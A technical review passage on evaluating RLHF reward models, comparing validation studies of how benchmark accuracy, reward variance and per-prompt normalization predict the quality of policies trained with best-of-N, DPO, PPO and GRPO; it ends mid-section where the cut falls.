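TAC captures more than accuracy does when people compare mixtures of outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. If a crash earned −100 instead, the average would be −1 and the parked car would rank higher, even though the order of the three outcomes would not change. A person who prefers the parked car therefore reveals something about the size of the rewards.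 To get the same information about a chatbot, raters would have to compare whole batches of answers, including occasional disastrous ones, and each judgment would take much longer.

Muslimani and colleagues do not cover language models. They tested TAC with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. With TAC scores, the practitioners picked functions that train good policies 41% more often, and nine of the 11 preferred having the scores. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), used TAC both to help people write reward functions and as a training objective for learned ones. TAC helped with the writing, but participants still went through their designs 40 times.

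Researchers who have a ground-truth reward can use TAC without human annotators. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models design the features of a reward function for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules or giving insulin. The paper then compares how this reward function and the true reward rank 500 simulated trajectories.

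*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Ou and colleagues, presents another metric, which uses human preferences to build a longer ranking. The method starts with a policy that imitates the rejected trajectories and improves it in steps until it behaves like the preferred ones. In theory, each policy is better than the one before. The metric is the correlation between this order and the reward model's ranking of the policies. It needs no reinforcement learning on the reward model being tested, and the researchers report that it beat existing metrics on grid-world and continuous-control tasks.

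They mention language models as a motivation, but their theory assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert policy that is optimal under the true reward. Preference data for chatbots don't fit this assumption. In many pairs, the same language model wrote both answers, and the preferred one is only the better of the two.

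## How well do these scores predict the result of RLHF?

An intrinsic score can replace training a policy only if reward models with better scores also produce better policies. To check this in a validation study, researchers score several reward models with an intrinsic test, train a policy with each one (or use each one for best-of-N), measure the quality of the results, and calculate the correlation between the intrinsic scores and the measured quality. In 2023, Shen and co-authors based their check on one pair of policies. The later studies use between nine and 113 reward models.

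These studies report different kinds of correlation. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's tau, which TAC is based on, equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of all pairs of reward models that a test puts in the right order.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gives 90 combinations.

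For each combination, accuracy is how often the copy agrees with the gold reward model about which of two RewardBench answers is better. The result of optimization is the share of the possible gain that the copy achieves:

share of gain = (gold score with the copy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold reward model − starting gold score)

If a policy starts with a gold score of 1 and reaches 3 when optimized with the gold reward model but 2.5 when optimized with the copy, then the copy achieves 75% of the possible gain, and the remaining 25% is policy regret.

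| Relationship between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Pairs in the right order, worked out from tau | 83% | 73% |

The last row means that a developer who picks the more accurate of two reward models for PPO would end up with the worse policy about 27% of the time.

Noisy annotation can't explain these misses, because the gold reward model provided both the labels and the final judgment, which made the labels perfect by construction. The test and the training also used the same prompts. Even without the unreliable human ratings that Shen and co-authors complain about, accuracy would still be an imperfect guide to the result of PPO.

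The figures are uncertain. The main experiment found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 for PPO, but an appendix to the same paper gives 0.48 for what appears to be the same setting, a KL penalty of zero. Flipping labels at random is also an unusually simple way to make reward models differ. In a further best-of-N test, the researchers varied either the size of the base model or the amount of training data. The correlation was much lower when they varied the amount of data.

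### Which test sets predict best?

Taking a test's answers only from the policy that developers are about to train did not consistently improve the test's predictions. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Answers from Vicuna, an older chatbot, gave correlations of 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO.

The quality of the answers mattered more than their origin. The most useful comparisons paired a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a good answer with a middling one for PPO. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further, so that it soon writes mostly good answers, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

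Testing more answers per prompt also improved the prediction. With two answers to each prompt, the correlation was 0.64 for both methods. With five answers, which make ten pairs, it rose to 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. The best of the other statistics tried on the five answers reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are small, and if people supply the labels, ranking five answers can take seven comparisons instead of one. For a fixed number of comparisons, extra answers per prompt still improved the prediction for best-of-N up to a point, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

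Calibration was a poor predictor in the same experiment. The usual measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results. Adding calibration to benchmarks, as Gehrmann recommends, may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding when to trust a reward model, but this experiment gives no reason to expect calibration to predict policy quality.

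Matching the subject of the test pairs to that of the prompts improved prediction for best-of-N but not for PPO. For best-of-N on math prompts, the result had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on math pairs and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other subject. For PPO on math prompts, the correlation with math accuracy was only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety pairs. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts at once, so what the policy learns from one subject can affect its answers on another.

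### What if all errors were random noise?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compares these results with a simple theory, called regressional Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it.) The theory assumes that a reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise:

score = gold reward + noise

If both parts follow a bell curve, then picking answers that score c points above average yields answers whose gold reward is, on average, d × c above average, where:

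d = variance of the gold reward / (variance of the gold reward + variance of the noise)

So d is the part of the apparent improvement that is real. The paper finds the link between d and accuracy numerically, but the relationship also has an exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

| Accuracy | Real part of the improvement (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
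| 90% | 90% |

If the theory were right, developers would need to know only a reward model's accuracy. With a 75% accurate reward model, a two-point gain in reward would always raise quality by one point, and quality would never fall, however hard developers optimized.

The experiments contradict both predictions. Some reward models had similar accuracy but very different values of d. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as gold, optimizing the copies with best-of-N hardly ever lowered the gold score. When the one with 15% flipped labels served as gold, the gold score eventually fell for nearly all the copies. Random noise alone can't cause this, so some of the errors must be systematic. Accuracy doesn't distinguish systematic errors from random ones.

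### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A simulation can't show whether a test predicts what people will think of a policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the PPE benchmark, went to the trouble of finding out. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and did the following:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts, most of them from users of Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each.
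2. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its favourite became the better answer in a preference pair, and a randomly chosen one became the worse answer.
3. They trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each set of pairs.
4. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the policy |
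|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual Arena scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, so training with those reward models brought no visible benefit, although all four reward models had done well on RewardBench. Larger reward models didn't give better results either. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2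 scored 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version.

Ordinary ranking accuracy, measured on separate votes from Chatbot Arena, predicted these scores best. Its Pearson correlation with the Arena results was 0.77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was a weaker predictor, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

Frick and colleagues also tried the system-level approach that Gehrmann's distinction suggests. They used each reward model to rank 20 existing chatbots and compared the ranking with one from human votes. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. A reward model can evidently rank chatbots well by average quality without being good at choosing between two answers from the same chatbot, which it has to do in training.

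A reward model's lower accuracy scores across subjects such as math, coding and hard prompts predicted the result of RLHF better than its mean accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80 instead of 0.77. The researchers suggest that the policy can exploit any subject in which the reward model is weak. This explanation fits what we know about overoptimization, but such a small difference among nine reward models is no evidence for it.

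### How much can nine reward models show?

To find the margin of error for a correlation, statisticians first convert it to a scale on which the errors follow a bell curve:

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.77, z is 1.02. The standard error is 1 / √(n − 3), which for nine reward models is 0.41. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.22 to 1.82, and converting back gives a range for r of 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation could be so weak that the test is nearly useless or so strong that nobody needs to train a policy. With more reward models, the same correlation would tell us much more:

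| Number of reward models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

Testing 50 reward models as thoroughly as Frick and colleagues tested nine would take 50 training runs and about 50,000 votes. At the labor prices of $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison quoted earlier, paying raters for those votes would cost $66,000 to $79,000.

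Searching through many metrics makes the problem worse. On the Arena votes alone, the researchers calculated 49 correlations, one for each of seven metrics in each of seven categories. A metric unrelated to policy quality has a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models. With 49 independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one would reach it is 31%. The real metrics overlap, so the risk is smaller. Accuracy was also the obvious candidate from the start, so its result is less suspect than the finding about the worst subject.

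A single reward model can also change the correlation substantially. From the scores that Frick and colleagues publish, we calculate a correlation of 0.66 between average accuracy on the checkable questions and the Arena scores for all nine reward models. Without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both, the correlation is 0.44.

The set-up also favoured the winning metric. Chatbot Arena supplied the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes, so a reward model that had learned Arena voters' preferences would do well at every stage. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlations with accuracy on the checkable questions didn't change. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop the Athene reward models, which took the first two places. These points don't invalidate the correlation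 of 0.77, but a company whose users differ from Arena voters should expect a lower one.

The negative correlation for RewardBench needs the same caution, because the researchers picked reward models that already had high scores on it. Small differences among high scores may reflect little except luck or tuning to the test. The result shows that RewardBench could no longer separate the best reward models in late 2024, but it isn't a reason for a developer to prefer reward models with low scores.

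### RewardBench 2, best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran the largest validation study. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to imitate good answers, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selected answers on the seven tests was 0.87. The 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91, but this is somewhat too narrow because many of the reward models are variants of one another.

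The experiment deliberately used a fairly weak policy because, when stronger ones were tried, so many of the 16 answers were correct that even a poor reward model could hardly pick a wrong one. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to policies whose answers vary a lot in quality, and best-of-N with a strong policy may be harder to predict.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy and tested the results on nine tasks. They don't reduce the outcome to one correlation, but they publish all the scores, so we can calculate it. It depends almost entirely on which reward models we include:

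| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three worst | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine good ones that match the policy | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The researchers trained the three worst reward models on flipped preferences as a control. The worst of them scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and training with it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Anyone could identify such a reward model with any test. Among the remaining reward models, higher benchmark scores are associated with worse policies.

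Five of the remaining 14 cause most of this reversal, because they don't match the policy. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from the ones used in PPO. All five score among the highest on the benchmark. One of them, with a score of 72.6%, was the best of all 17 at best-of-N, but PPO with it produced a policy that averaged 54.5, barely above the starting point. A matching reward model that scored 49.8% produced a policy that averaged 60.2.

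It's surprising that the mismatch matters so much, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers couldn't easily test reward models from more distant families, because those use different tokenizers and would have required extra work on the PPO software. They repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) and found the same gap. But if the Llama-based reward models give scores on a different scale, both penalties could have been wrong for them. Three reward models aren't enough to tell whether the cause is their origin or something that happened to correlate with it.

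The DPO experiment on Chatbot Arena doesn't settle this either. InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best Llama policy, and one of the reward models that led to no improvement was based on Llama 3.1.

For the nine good reward models that match the policy, RewardBench 2 scores hardly predict the results of PPO. The scores run from 49.8% to 68.5%, yet the policies' averages all lie between 59.5 and 60.7, so the correlation of −0.26 mostly reflects noise. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO reaches about the same quality with any decent reward model, which agrees with the small differences Ivison and colleagues found.

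Choosing a different benchmark wouldn't help, because RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE show the same pattern for these 17 reward models. No single score could predict both best-of-N and PPO results well, because the two have a correlation of −0.54 among the 14 reward models that remain after removing the failures. The researchers advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) and applying it to a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

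### Predicting overoptimization in math

Math avoids any dispute about what people prefer, because an answer is right or wrong. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used it to compare 16 ways of building a test set. They collected 14 existing reward models and measured how strongly each one leads to overoptimization:

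γ = area between the true-quality curve and the reward curve / area under the true-quality curve

Both curves show how a score changes as best-of-N selects from more answers, up to 1,024. γ is zero when the reward model's curve follows true quality exactly, and it grows as the reward climbs further away from true quality. Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 answers, so the researchers looked for a small test set that would predict it.

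They report r², the square of the correlation, which looks lower than r for the same data. An r² of 0.7, for example, is a correlation of 0.84. These are some of their results with one of their two policies:

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
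| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's math section. Human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, because people skip steps that they do in their heads. A reward model can therefore separate the two groups without checking any math. The test becomes informative when both solutions come from language models. The third and fourth rows show that extra incorrect answers help only if they contain different mistakes, and that three versions of the same answer add almost nothing.

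The same group had already reported a similar contrast in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). Scores on their benchmark RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones, correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while scores on RewardBench correlated weakly.

The usefulness of γ is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that it closely predicts best-of-N results, but this is partly circular, because γ is calculated from best-of-N results on the same math problems. Its link with PPO results, where r² was above 0.7, is better evidence.

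They also claim that Goodhart's law applies to test design, and conclude that designers shouldn't aim for the highest possible correlation with γ. One of the test sets that predicted γ best, with an r² close to 0.9, had an r² of 0.74 with the results of PPO, while another design reached 0.83. The advice is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it. The two PPO figures correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and with 14 reward models the 95% interval for the lower correlation runs from 0.61 to 0.96, which includes the higher one. With 16 designs compared, some are also likely to change rank by chance.

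### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasoning, which can also be measured. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) took two of these models that score about the same on standard benchmarks, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but with RRM-32B, its average score on these tests collapsed.

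| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE | 62.4% | 36.9% |

In an example from the paper, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is a cold lecture on anxiety. A reward model that picks the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points gets the pair right, but a policy trained with that model may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

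To detect such cases, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair and then judge whether the reward model's reasoning captured the same decisive point. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasoning. On HelpSteer3, it is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, although their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point.

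The reported correlation with policy quality is 0.37 for ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 for the fidelity score. These figures are provisional until we know how many policies they are based on. With only six policies, for instance, the 95% intervals would be −0.63 to 0.91 and 0.60 to 0.99, which overlap. Ordinary accuracy was also unlikely to predict policy quality well, because it hardly varies. All the generative reward models and model judges in the comparison score between 72% and 80% on HelpSteer3, while their fidelity scores range from 31% to 74%.

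The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, and it has the lowest share of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks, between 1.6% and 5.6%. On PPE, it agrees with human votes 62.7% of the time, less often than most of the other large models, but nearly all of its correct verdicts count as well reasoned. The researchers checked its judgments against those of human annotators, but part of the score probably measures how much a reward model reasons like Gemini. This circularity wouldn't explain why one policy collapsed and the other didn't.

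Training a reward model only for accuracy can make its reasoning worse. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. They report that reward models trained this second way also produced better policies. This supports the fidelity score more strongly than a correlation would, because the researchers deliberately changed the reasoning and the policies improved. However, the evidence applies only to reward models that produce written explanations, and those explanations may not be what caused the verdicts.

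### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of quality | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-N and PPO | Gold reward model | Spearman 0.75 and 0.61 for accuracy |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Pearson 0.77 for accuracy on votes; negative for RewardBench |
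| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | Seven tests | Pearson 0.87 for RewardBench 2 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | Pearson 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberate failures |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-N and PPO | Correct math answers | r² up to 0.83 with PPO for the best designs, low for existing benchmarks |
| Lai and colleagues | 2, compared directly | Reinforcement learning | Tests in four areas | Equal accuracy, opposite results |

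The method of optimization explains part of the difference. In both *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and the study by Malik and colleagues, benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO. Best-of-N only chooses among answers from the starting policy, and a test set can contain similar answers. PPO changes the policy so that it moves away from them. DPO lies between the two. In the Arena experiment, the reward models ranked answers from the starting policy once and did not score the trained policy's answers, so there was less room for overoptimization. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to PPO.

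The spread of the reward models' scores matters at least as much. Suppose that policy quality rises steadily with the benchmark score, plus some unrelated variation that stays the same size. If a wide range of scores gives a correlation of 0.87, a range half as wide gives 0.66, and one a quarter as wide gives 0.40. The benchmark is equally good in all three cases, since each extra point brings the same average improvement. Correlations will therefore be higher in a study that includes reward models with flipped labels than in one that compares only the top of a leaderboard. Developers usually choose between reward models that are all fairly good, so the lower correlations are closer to their situation. The correlations above 0.8 for MRMBench also come from a wide range, since its ten reward models differed greatly in the amount of training data.

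How well a score predicts the result also depends on how the policy is judged. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8% on RewardBench 2, higher than most reward models of its generation, but the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model on Chatbot Arena. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether answers are true, safe and on topic, whereas Arena voters also respond to style. A gold reward model, a crowd of voters and a set of math problems can each rank the same policies differently, so a correlation with one is little evidence of a correlation with the others. None of these studies measured the same set of policies in all three ways.

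## Why can a more accurate reward model produce a worse policy?

In some of the validation studies, reward models that ranked answers well still produced mediocre policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

### How strong is the evidence for the paradox?

Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, a family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied how long they trained each reward model, which gave them a range of accuracies. Accuracy here means classifying answers correctly, for example as factual or not, rather than ranking pairs correctly. They then trained policies with PPO and used other reward models to score the finished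 policies.

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models they were judging. If both learned from the same data, which seems likely, the judges should have favoured policies trained with the most accurate reward models, so their limited accuracy doesn't explain why a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

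A more accurate reward model might produce a worse policy by chance. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, and they looked for the best policy among many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally good for training and only luck separated the resulting policies, a less accurate model would seem better than the most accurate one 90% of the time. A convincing test would repeat each run with several seeds and show that policy quality falls as accuracy rises past some point.

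The researchers attribute the result to overfitting but don't test that explanation. In the relevance and completeness tasks, the reward model that produced the best policy gave its policy more variable rewards than the most accurate one did, but in the factuality task its rewards were less variable. As the researchers acknowledge, these results come from one dataset, one kind of reward model and small policies.

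### Reward variance

The spread of the rewards is central to a theory from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the average squared distance between the reward for an answer and the policy's average reward on that prompt:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average reward for x)²

The averages run over the answers that the policy actually writes.

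In this invented example, a policy gives three answers to the sky question equally often. The reward model "Timid" ranks them perfectly but gives them almost the same score. The reward model "Bold" swaps the bottom two, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly, for a ranking accuracy of 67%.

| Answer | True quality | Timid | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, well explained | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
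| Scattering, with no explanation | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| The sea | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, then changes each logit in proportion to:

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

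Timid's average reward is 0.51, so it pushes the best answer up by 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. Bold's average is 0.4, so it pushes the best answer up by 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17, which is 50 times as much. After ten updates with a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, the policy trained with Bold gives the best answer 84% of the time, compared with 34% for the policy trained with Timid. Timid would need more than 500 updates to reach 84%.

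Timid is still the better choice for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. For N = 2, the average true quality is 0.72 with Timid and 0.61 with Bold. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

For policy-gradient training, they prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least:

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

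Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the average reward.

Their second theorem uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, as in the example. A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve such a policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one does so quickly. The inaccurate reward model scores one very good answer far above the rest and ranks the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%.

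Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The proofs also concern the speed of training, not its final result. With enough updates, Timid leads to the best answer too, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

### What happened in the experiments?

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on gold labels, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers the same way as the gold model but gave them scores that were closer together.

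| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

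They trained the policies with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training on the imperfect model, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall, which is ordinary overoptimization. Policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy.

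The strength of the link between variance and quality depends on the setting. These are the Pearson correlations with the rise in gold score after one epoch:

| Setting | Reward variance | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.73 |

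With six reward models, the 95% interval for the highest correlation in the variance column runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Variance predicted the rise in the reward model's own score much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, because a large spread of scores speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right.

The researchers built the low-variance reward model by dividing the gold rewards by 1,000 for half of the training prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. This reward model therefore gave the policy almost no information on half of the prompts, so slower progress was to be expected. They report that changing the proportion of prompts or the scaling factor made little difference to the trends.

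### Does normalizing the rewards remove the problem?

In the invented example, multiplying all of Timid's scores by 50 would make it reinforce the best answer as strongly as Bold does. This suggests that low variance may only reflect the scale of the scores, which developers can change.

Razin and colleagues already normalized each reward model by scoring 5,000 answers to 500 prompts and dividing all its rewards by the standard deviation of those scores. The "reward variance" in their tables is therefore roughly the share of the total variation that lies between answers to the same prompt, which is only about a quarter for the gold reward model. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt changes no preferences, but it usually increases the total variation, and dividing by the larger total shrinks the gaps between answers to the same prompt. To avoid this, they repeated the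 Pythia-1B experiment with a normalization based only on variation within prompts. The correlation between their original variance measure and the gold score fell from 0.41 to 0.28.

They also tried multiplying the rewards and saw no change in the trends. They attribute this to noise in the gradient, which grows along with the signal. The optimizer may be another reason. They used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every reward by the same number hardly changes the updates, except by weakening the KL penalty relative to the rewards.

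Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) normalizes each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers to the prompt and uses this formula, as written out in *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning:

normalized reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the group contains the three sky answers, normalization changes Timid's scores to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and Bold's to 1.40, −0.84 and −0.56. True quality would now rise about 25% faster at first with Timid than with Bold, so normalization removes the effect in this idealized case.

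Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation cancels the factor of 1,000, so it should also undo most of the damage to the low-variance reward model in the experiment. But Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with four public reward models, not with this one, so the most informative test of whether normalization solves the problem is missing.

In the reported GRPO runs, the best reward model still seemed to depend on the policy, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. These runs appear to have sampled two answers per prompt. With groups of two, the better-scoring answer always gets the same normalized reward, however small the gap, so GRPO uses little except the ranking. Two of the reward models each had 70.0% accuracy on the answers of a Pythia-1B policy, but one raised the gold score by 0.131 and the other by 0.067. The more successful one had the lower variance,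 so neither accuracy nor variance explains the difference.

Normalization also has drawbacks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower limit proportional to 1 / reward variance. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth and all else is equal, that limit rises a hundredfold. A reward model with scores as close together as Timid's would also need to be very precise, because a change of 0.02 caused by wording would be enough to reverse its rankings, and GRPO would scale up those mistakes as if they were large differences in reward.

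If every answer in a group gets the same reward, normalization has no difference to enlarge. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers groups in which every answer is correct and adds artificial answers with zero reward. With eight correct answers, adding one zero-reward answer gives each correct answer a normalized reward of 0.33, and adding eight gives it 0.97. Adding more always increases the normalized reward, but the paper argues that a larger value doesn't mean better performance.

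Small gaps between rewards can also be correct, because the answers to a prompt may all be about equally good. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation then turns trivial differences into strong preferences. *Plan-R1* makes a similar point about tasks with several objectives, where the size of a reward indicates which objective matters more.

Whether per-prompt normalization helps in practice seems to depend on the model. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that it beat both no normalization and a single normalization for all prompts at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. Ge's theory predicts gains only when the spread of rewards differs between prompts, as it does by design in the low-variance reward model above.

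### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Low variance can slow down training even when every ranking is right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask the opposite question, which is how much harm a wrong reward does. Their analysis starts from the rule used in the sky example, written for the case where training on one answer has no side effects on others:

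rate of change of an answer's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground quickly only if it is already fairly common and scores above average. Two types of error are therefore usually benign:

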